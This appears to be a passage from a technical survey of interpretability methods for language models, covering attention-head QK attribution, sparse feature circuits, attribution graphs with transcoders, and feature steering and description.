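The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The relevant query feature represented numbers separated by an interval of 5 and matched "5" but not "6". So the heads appear to check several kinds of agreement, though the researchers don't yet know how many.

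### What heads do on ordinary text

A QK attribution explains the attention between two tokens in one text. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues built a tool to see whether the explanation holds more widely. The tool shows a head's attention patterns over a large dataset alongside its QK attributions, and they used it on several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of these is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. In the top feature pair, the query feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head differs from a literal induction head only in where it attends. It copies in the usual way, turning a feature for the current token being a line break into one that promotes a line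 break.

Other heads in the same model match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". A test that uses exact repeats as a proxy for an induction feature would count the rhyme case as a false positive, even though the feature would be doing the same job as on repeated tokens. The standard induction score also misses these heads when they match features rather than tokens. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while fuzzier matching appears in the middle layers.

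A second head shows that an explanation can fit individual examples and still be wrong about the range of inputs the head handles. The model's tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also links the parts of long words and attends from one line break to the previous one. The QK attributions paired "current token is 1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions on individual examples had shown this limit.

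The third head's pattern was hard to read from examples. It attended between places and people, but it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" and not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This suggested that the head attends to items that do *not* belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had ignored the relation, the foreign city would have received the most attention about 20% of the time.

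The head's weights are consistent with this result. The researchers took the head's query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, subtracted the average of each, and measured their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

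On ordinary text, however, many of the head's examples did not clearly fit. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". QK attribution showed a Zambia feature active on "a", where an earlier head had written it after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. But replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, so naming a country other than Zambia explains only part of the original 0.87.

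Luger and colleagues also reexamined a head that the 2025 study had found while the model answered multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the head's attention score depended on a "correct answer" feature on the key side. But none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seemed to have a more general role of copying content that the model had marked as relevant, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues could not describe that role precisely enough to test it.

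### Rules that predict when a feature fires

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to turn these interactions into rules that cover all text. For a feature in a head's output with encoder vector u, they give each possible feature in the head's input two kinds of score:

```
value score of j        = d_jᵀ W_Vᵀ u        (what copying j does to the output feature)
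attention score of i, j = d_iᵀ W_QK d_j      (how strongly i at the query attends to j)
```

A key feature with a high value score and a query feature that attends to it together form a *skip-gram rule*. The researchers give the example "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", where the dots stand for any text in between. An *absence rule* describes an exception, such as Montreal, where people mainly speak French. A *counting rule* depends on how often something has appeared.

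They trained an SAE on each head of GPT-2 Small and sampled 100 features per head. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 query features that attend most to each of them. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by a gradient estimate of their importance, and kept the highest-ranked pairs as rules. A rule predicts that the output feature is active if the query feature is active at the current token and the key feature is active at that token or an earlier one.

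Around 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well. For example, one feature in the first layer fires on "then" after an earlier "If", and a single pair explains most of its behaviour. Adding more pairs improved the predictions. The gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer pairs than the weight ranking, but had lower precision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was generally lower in later layers, where the features also needed more rules.

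These results probably make the rules look more precise than they are. Friedman and colleagues tested them on each feature's strongest activations and on random text where the feature was off, so the tests seldom included near misses. They also assigned a precision of 1 to any rule that never predicted the feature would activate.

Absence rules are a common source of near misses. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of web addresses, but stays off if "twitter" has appeared. The scores explain why:

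| Key feature | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Because a head's attention weights sum to one, attention to "twitter" leaves less for "://". The value score of "twitter" is almost zero, so the feature seems to turn off mainly because it loses the input from "://".

Someone reading the feature's activating examples would see web addresses without "twitter" and would have no reason to notice that the word was missing. A random sample of inactive examples wouldn't help much, because few would contain a Twitter address. The head's attention can produce this exception, even though it looks like feature absorption.

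For each feature, Friedman and colleagues looked for a *distractor*, meaning a key feature with a negative value score that attracts more attention than the best skip-gram key. They found one for most features, and for more than a quarter even in the first layer. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and the output feature was weaker in them on average. For the first layer, they also added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of matching texts, and the activation fell further with each copy. Any extra token takes some attention, though, so a neutral word might also cause part of this fall.

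Counting rules are harder to extract, and the researchers isolated only a few. One first-layer feature tends to be stronger when the word "games" has appeared several times. A head can count this way if it otherwise attends to the first token of the text. Suppose that, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, the first token has a weight of 4 and each "games" has a weight of 1. One "games" then receives 1/5 of the attention, two together receive 2/6, and four together receive 4/8, so the feature's input grows with the count.

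### Query specialists and key hubs

Many features that promote no recognisable output token may instead direct attention. Liu and Deng looked for such features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by calculating how each feature would interact with every other in the next layer's heads. For each head, they treated the whole SAE dictionary as if every feature were a separate token, and applied a softmax to the resulting scores. They then defined two roles:

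- A *query specialist* gives more than 95% of its attention to just ten key features in at least one head.
- A *key hub* receives more than 25% of the attention, on average, from the ten query features that attend to it most in at least one head.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Such large differences between models are partly due to the SAEs. The Llama dictionary has twice as many features as the one for Gemma 2 9B, and if an SAE splits one role among several features, each gets a lower score. In Gemma, the shares also rose and fell every two layers, as the model alternated between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the full text. Features that failed the test for recognisable output tokens tended to have higher attention scores than those that passed, although in Llama's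 early layers, features that recognise input tokens could have the higher scores.

Liu and Deng tested the predictions by ablation because no real text contains a whole dictionary laid out as tokens. They ablated up to 100 features of each kind in each sampled layer and looked at the head where each feature's predicted role was strongest. As a control, they ablated a feature that had neither role in any head, fired at the same position in the same prompt, and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

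For query specialists, they measured how much the distribution of attention from that position changed. The change was larger than the control's in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and the median ratio of the change to the control's ranged from 43 to 2,161. For key hubs, they measured the change in average attention from later tokens. It was larger than the control's in 88% to 98% of pairs, with median ratios of 9 to 37.

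These ratios probably overstate how special the features are. As in Liu and Deng's tests of output tokens, the controls may have been less active than the chosen features. The researchers also picked the head where the chosen feature should matter most, while the control might have acted through another head. For key hubs, the median change in average attention was also small, at most 0.3 percentage points, although averaging over 50 to 80 later tokens would dilute a large effect on one of them.

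### Competition, position and small contributions

QK attribution explains attention scores, but what a head copies depends on its attention weights, and those depend on the scores of all the other tokens. In the cat example, the score of "sat" was 5.0. If "barked" has the same "verb" feature but not "previous token was 'cat'", its score is 1.7. Suppose that "mat" has a score of 0 and that these are the only three tokens:

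| Feature pair removed | Attention to "sat" | "barked" | "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| "Current token is 'cat'" and "previous token was 'cat'" | 53.3% | 39.5% | 7.2% |
| "A verb is due" and "verb" | 93.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The verb pair supplies 30% of the score for "sat", but removing it hardly changes the attention because the score for "barked" falls by the same amount. A researcher who looked only at the scores for "sat" would overestimate how much this pair affects the attention.

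Conversely, a head may attend to one token because a feature lowers the score of another. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions at every position, but they have to find the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule like "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by giving A higher scores than B. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal that rule.

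Competition also makes it harder to train a dictionary for attention scores. As *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* explains, much of the variation in scores is among tokens that score so low they receive almost no attention. A dictionary that reconstructs the scores accurately would use much of its capacity on differences that have little effect.

Feature pairs alone also don't account for token position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key calculation according to where the tokens are, so a feature pair no longer has a single weight and the residual stream alone doesn't determine the attention score. In the "Aunt Sally" study, Kamath and colleagues left position out. But if a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the title just before it, and the pair "first name" and "title preceding a name" can't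 explain how the head attends to the right one.

The number of terms is a problem even without position. If 100 features are active at each of two tokens, there are 10,000 feature pairs, and many small contributions can together matter as much as a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn a simpler set of pairs, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature, but they couldn't match the model's attention patterns closely with a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the dictionary's effect, however many features it had. Some matched surnames, and others matched syllables that start with C or K.

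*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of an attention score the nameable parts explain, without using an SAE. The method compares a head's queries and keys when a chosen property matches and when it doesn't, and the difference isolates the directions that represent the property. Whatever lies outside these directions is an explicit remainder.

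Researchers applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask where one of them is. The object's identity and its place in the list directed the attention. Exchanging the directions for both properties between two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while exchanging random directions had almost no effect. In another test, on heads that pick out items of a given category, exchanging the category directions moved only some of the attention. The method works only for properties that researchers have thought of in advance.

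Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. On ten attribution graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs than in the original. This makes the new model easier to study, but the original may do the same task differently.

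The attention head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple parts and found that the parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one pair of query and key parts detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". Luger and colleagues also suspect that some attention behaviours are spread across several heads, but in May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real large language model.

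## Following a feature's effect through later features

The "board" feature has only one MLP after it, so most of its effect goes straight to the logits. In a deeper model, a feature can also act by activating other features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) gives an example from the small model Pythia-70M. When a list runs "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step", an induction feature detects that "Step" came before "3" and copies information from the "3". Induction alone would make the model repeat "3", but the model also has succession features, which increment many numbers and letters. The induction and succession features together activate a later feature that turns "3" into "4" in lists of this kind. The induction feature's logit weights would not show that it helps activate this later feature.

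Features probably often act through later features, because every later attention head and MLP can use what a feature adds to the residual stream, and only about a quarter of features in Gemma 2 passed Liu and Deng's test for recognisable output tokens.

### Indirect effects and how to estimate them

Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The *indirect effect* of a feature a is the change in m when a researcher runs "The teacher" but gives a the value it has on "The teachers":

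```
IE(a) = m(clean prompt, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean prompt)
```

This is ordinary activation patching. It measures the part of the prompt's effect on the output that passes through the feature, along all the feature's paths to the output, including the direct one. If there is only one prompt, researchers set the replacement activation, a_patch, to zero.

The exact calculation needs a separate run for each feature. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the features at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients:

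```
IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)
```

The estimate assumes that m changes at a constant rate from a_clean to a_patch. A later ReLU can break this assumption. Suppose a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other, and it affects the output only through a later feature b = ReLU(a − 1), with m = b. Then b is 2 on the clean prompt. As a falls, b falls at the same rate until a reaches 1, and then b stays at 0.

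| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real intervention | 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Gradient at a = 3 | 1 × (0 − 3) | −3 |
| Average gradient at ten points | 0.6 × (0 − 3) | −1.8 |

The last row uses *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over evenly spaced points between the two values. Here the points are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 0 at four of them and 1 at the other six.

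The simple estimate can also miss an effect completely. If b = ReLU(1 − a), then b is off on the clean prompt and the gradient is zero, although setting a to 0 would raise m by 1. Integrated gradients give an estimate of 1.2.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with real interventions on 30 prompts. The simple estimate was accurate for most SAE features but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the researchers used them with ten points. This method takes more computation because features that depend on one another need separate calculations.

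### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues use these estimates to find a *circuit*, a small network of features that accounts for a behaviour. They start with SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE feature at each token position is a node. Each SAE's reconstruction error is also a node, so the nodes still add up to the model's real activations.

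The researchers estimate every node's indirect effect, average it over a set of prompts, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold. They then estimate the links between the remaining nodes. The link from an earlier node u to a later node d is the effect that u has on the output by changing d directly, with the nodes in between held fixed:

```
link(u, d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u, nodes in between held fixed) × (u_patch − u_clean)
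```

A second threshold removes weak links.

They tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. One version of the task has a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". To test whether a circuit C is sufficient, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed its *faithfulness*:

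```
faithfulness = (m with only C − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)
```

A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does only as well as the model with every node set to its average. If the circuit is necessary, the rest of the model should have a faithfulness close to 0 without it. The researchers tested this by ablating the circuit's nodes and measuring the faithfulness of everything else.

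| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance on the task, whereas getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The table makes the features look better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An error node is a whole vector with no interpretation and can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance fell severely without the error nodes for the residual stream, while removing only those for attention and MLPs did less damage. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words from the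 prompts used to find the circuit.

The circuits that people inspected were smaller and explained less. For subject-verb agreement across a clause, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits contain features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Other features detect the end of the clause and help move information about the subject's number to that position. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase if its main noun is plural. This is a plausible account of how the models do the task, but both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they reproduced only about a fifth of the performance.

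### Removing features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether a circuit can help someone fix a model. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers learned to rely heavily on gender. In a method called SHIFT, a person examines the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. The researchers removed 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit.

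They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often the output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender, where 50% means that gender has no influence:

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
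| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining on the same biased data without the removed features, the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data.

Removing random SAE features had no effect, but random features are a weak control. For a better comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to automatically select the same number of features by their influence on gender predictions. Removing these gave a profession accuracy of 88.5% in Pythia and 80.8% in Gemma. Removing the features chosen by human judgment worked as well in one model and somewhat worse in the other. The researchers could not choose neurons by judgment because they could not tell what the neurons meant.

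SHIFT is good evidence that people can use feature descriptions to predict which features carry an unwanted signal. But the researchers had built the dataset around gendered words, which are easy to recognise, so a subtler bias might be harder to spot.

### An exact graph of an induction circuit

Gradient estimates are necessary because MLPs are nonlinear, which is also why recursive DFA can't pass through them. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each MLP with a transcoder. If they also hold the attention patterns fixed, every link between two active features is linear, and a feature's activation is the exact sum of the contributions it receives.

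Some contributions are negative. One feature in GPT-2 Small activates inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the feature for opening brackets contributes about 104% of this feature's activation at the "1"s and 314% at the "3". A single contribution can exceed 100% because other features, mainly the one for closing brackets, subtract from the activation. They subtract more at the "3" because one of the two pairs of brackets has already closed.

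Ge and colleagues find a circuit by tracing an output backwards and dropping any node whose contribution is below a threshold. They drop nodes during the backward pass, so an earlier feature gets no credit for an effect that passes through a dropped node. On 20 prompts from the indirect-object task, circuits found this way recovered more of the right answer's logit than circuits of the same size found by dropping nodes afterwards. Adding up the contributions from the start of the graph shows how much of the output the circuit accounts for. This requires no ablation, so self-repair can't affect the result.

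With this method they traced induction in the sentence about WebM video, where head 5.1 copies information from the first "M" to a feature on the second "Web". To explain why the head attends to that "M", they split its attention score into pairs of features and traced the important ones back in turn:

1. At the second "Web", a feature for the current token "Web" matches features on the first "M" that mean "the previous token was 'Web'".
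2. Those features get their information mainly through head 2.2, which attends to the previous token.
3. Head 2.2 attends there largely because of features from the first attention layer that collect information about position.

The graph covers the marking, matching and copying steps of induction in a 12-layer model. However, it is based on one sentence, and the researchers dropped all reconstruction errors, so it omits anything the dictionaries failed to capture.

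### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the same idea to larger models. Their *attribution graphs* use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If y_ℓ is the output of the MLP in layer ℓ, the reconstruction is

```
y_ℓ ≈ sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of (decoder from layer k to layer ℓ) × (activations in layer k)
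```

A cross-layer transcoder can represent a signal that many layers amplify in turn as one feature instead of a long chain of near-copies. In graphs of one prompt, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about 50% of prompts. The test left out easy cases, where the model had been more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they make three adjustments that bring the replacement into exact agreement with the original:

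- They freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original run.
- They freeze the denominators in the normalisation steps.
- At every token and layer, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

The added differences are the graph's *error nodes*. They contribute to later features but have no inputs, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

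With everything else frozen, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation function. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

```
link(s, t) = (activation of s) × w(s, t)
```

where w(s, t) adds up all the ways in which the decoder vectors of s reach the encoder vector of t, either along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads.

The full graph may have millions of links. To find the important nodes, the researchers take the absolute values of the links and scale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They then multiply the values along each path to the output and add up the results. For example, if "say DAG" gets 60% of its input from "say D", and "say D" gets half of its input from "Digital", then "Digital" has an influence of 0.3 on "say DAG" by this route. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and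 loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

These labels come from a graph of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG".

### How interventions check the graph

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original only if the two work the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about a graph in which a "Texas" feature leads to the answer "Austin". Researchers checked the graph by replacing "Texas" with "California" in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

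Ameisen and colleagues ran similar checks for each of their case studies. In the acronym example, they set the features in one group to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicted. In another example, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the graph has two parallel paths, one from "sport" and one from "Michael Jordan". Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less.

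These checks are less demanding than they look, because if feature A directly activates feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. The experiment also freezes the attention patterns, so it repeats nearly the same arithmetic as the graph. A more meaningful test is whether the effect continues from B to later features and the output. The researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. Setting features to zero often did not change the answer, so they used negative values.

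Two broader tests did not depend on chosen examples:

- **Single features.** On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph.
- **The whole replacement model.** They made the same small changes in the original and in the replacement, and compared the results. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the difference in size was already considerable, and both measures got worse with each further layer.

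The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for effects over the next few layers and much less reliable for long chains of effects. Both tests kept attention fixed, so neither measures the effects a feature has by changing where a head attends.

### Whether a link holds on other prompts

The methods differ in what they hold fixed, which affects how far their links generalise:

| | Sparse feature circuits | Ge and colleagues' graphs | Attribution graphs |
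|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | original | one transcoder per layer | cross-layer transcoder |
| Attention patterns | can change | fixed, then explained separately | fixed |
| Reconstruction errors | nodes | removed | nodes without inputs |
| Size of a link | estimated | exact in the replacement | exact in the replacement |
| Text | usually many prompts | one prompt | one prompt |

How a method handles attention is crucial for studying induction. In a sparse feature circuit, the gradient passes through the attention calculation, so the circuit, unlike a standard attribution graph, can include a feature that matters only because it makes attention heads attend to its position.

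Averaging over many prompts makes a circuit more general, but it can also merge separate mechanisms. Marks and colleagues automatically sorted text into thousands of groups by how Pythia-70M seemed to make its predictions, and found a circuit for each. In one group, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit for this group combined two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "excited to", and one for objects, as in "asked us to".

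A graph of a single prompt may not describe how the model handles other prompts. Part of each link's strength comes from the transcoder's weights alone and is the same on every prompt, but a link between two tokens also depends on how much the attention heads attend from one to the other. Different prompts may also activate different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

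The fixed part of a link, or *virtual weight*, is also hard to interpret by itself. With millions of features in the same residual stream, some pairs have large weights by chance, even though they are never active together. The researchers therefore multiply the virtual weight V by a measure of how often the features occur together:

```
TWERA = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)
```

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and the later feature, and TWERA stands for *target-weighted expected residual attribution*. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. This weighting made many more of the strongest links interpretable, but it also makes the ranking depend partly on the text used for the averages, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes as a serious limitation. It can also hide inhibition, since a feature that always switches another one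 off is never active at the same time as that feature.

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic used TWERA to distinguish features that look alike. When they asked a model for the color of grass, two features were active. Both fired on text about green and promoted tokens related to green, but only one changed the answer when suppressed. That feature's strongest links led to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other feature's strongest links led to features for hexadecimal color codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked about the hex value of green.

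The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank three to five similar features by how likely each was to change an answer. They scored each ranking from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last, so random rankings would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 |
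| All three | 0.355 |

Knowing the later features helped more than knowing the promoted tokens, but the guesses were still poor. The test had only ten groups of features, and the researchers describe the work as preliminary.

### Tests of attribution graphs in 2026

Other groups have reproduced the method. According to Neuronpedia, their graphs are generally sensible, with some missing pieces and some components that nobody can interpret. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. This score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced to input tokens rather than error nodes. It measures how complete a graph is, but a complete graph can still describe the wrong mechanism. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) found no dedicated study of whether attribution graphs are faithful to the original model.

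*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses small artificial networks, where the right answer is known, to show that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations. Suppose the original model computes B from A and then C from B. Since a cross-layer feature can write to any later layer, the feature for A can produce both outputs itself, and the graph no longer shows that C depends on B. The transcoder's output still matches the model's, but a researcher who relied on the graph would wrongly expect ablating B to have no effect on C. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case of this in a real model. With one transcoder per layer, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature and the two then reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

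An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses toy models to show that single-layer transcoders can also match a model's outputs through a mechanism different from the model's own. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured how closely learned features match the true ones in a model built so that the true features are known. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. This supports using transcoders to trace circuits, but the transcoder's features still differed noticeably from the true ones even though its reconstruction error was only 1%.

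In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. These *neuron features* were a small part of most dictionaries but accounted for around half or more of all activations in late layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder.

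Other features had a much weaker connection to the MLP. When the researchers compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input, the match came mainly from neuron features. Most features that reappeared in a second training run were also neuron features, at least in smaller dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Reappeared in another run | Of these, neuron features |
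|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

If a feature appears in only one training run, links to or from it may describe the transcoder rather than the model. The feature could also be part of another valid way to divide up the same computation, but the poor match with the MLP's responses makes that less likely.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model without a transcoder, by keeping only the most active neurons at each token and correcting the MLP's output with one trained matrix. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, but it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use this correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Transcoders were still far better at representing specific two-word phrases, and graphs made with the Gemma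 Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs made from neurons.

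## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it and expect strengthening the feature to produce more text of that kind. This expectation can be wrong because the feature may activate on one kind of text and promote another, or because its effect on the output may change from prompt to prompt.

### Input features and output features

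In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from *output features*, which push the model towards recognisable tokens. They score each feature for both roles, starting from the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights.

The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The *output score* requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly strengthen the feature. They then take the highest-ranked token on the list and calculate

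```
P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability
output score = P(feature strengthened) − P(feature unchanged)
```

The rank factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, so a high score means the feature made one of its own tokens very probable.

Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the difference. The researchers steered each one while the model continued a sentence that began "She saw":

| | "primary" feature, layer 8 | "hair" feature, layer 22 |
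|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Moderate steering | "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
| Strong steering | repeats "school" | repeats "hair" |

The "primary" feature seems to indicate to later layers that the current word is "primary", so the model continues as if it had just read that word. The feature affects the output, but steering with it would not make the model produce the word "primary".

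Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores close to zero. Both scores were low in the layers between. Steering with the few features that scored high on both tended to produce odd results. For example, "contact" was the top token listed for one feature, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses".

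The input score probably depends on Gemma's shared embedding and unembedding matrix. In Llama 3.1, which has separate matrices, an early feature could detect "primary" just as reliably and still get a low input score.

A highly selective feature doesn't necessarily have a large effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten features that each respond to a particular name. The three most selective, for "Sid", "Eve" and "Adam", had the three smallest effects under ablation, and the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that more selective features have smaller effects and doesn't support the opposite.

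### Descriptions based on outputs

Automatic descriptions have the same weakness, because the explainer usually receives only examples that activate the feature. In a manual check of 50 features from a Gemma 2 SAE, *automating interpretability with agents 2* found that 38% of the explanations failed, some because they described an input pattern when the feature was about predicting the output.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead give the explainer information about how the feature affects the output. One method, *VocabProj*, supplies the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights. The other, *TokenChange*, strengthens the feature on 32 random prompts and supplies the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Only TokenChange includes the feature's effects through later layers.

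They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the first five had to activate it more on average. For the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one made by steering the feature and two by steering random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for residual stream features in Gemma 2:

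| Information given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Activating examples and TokenChange | 67.0% | 61.9% |

Combining input and output information helped on both tests. In one example, the feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Either fact alone is misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, the input and output descriptions were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, one description was more general or the two complemented each other.

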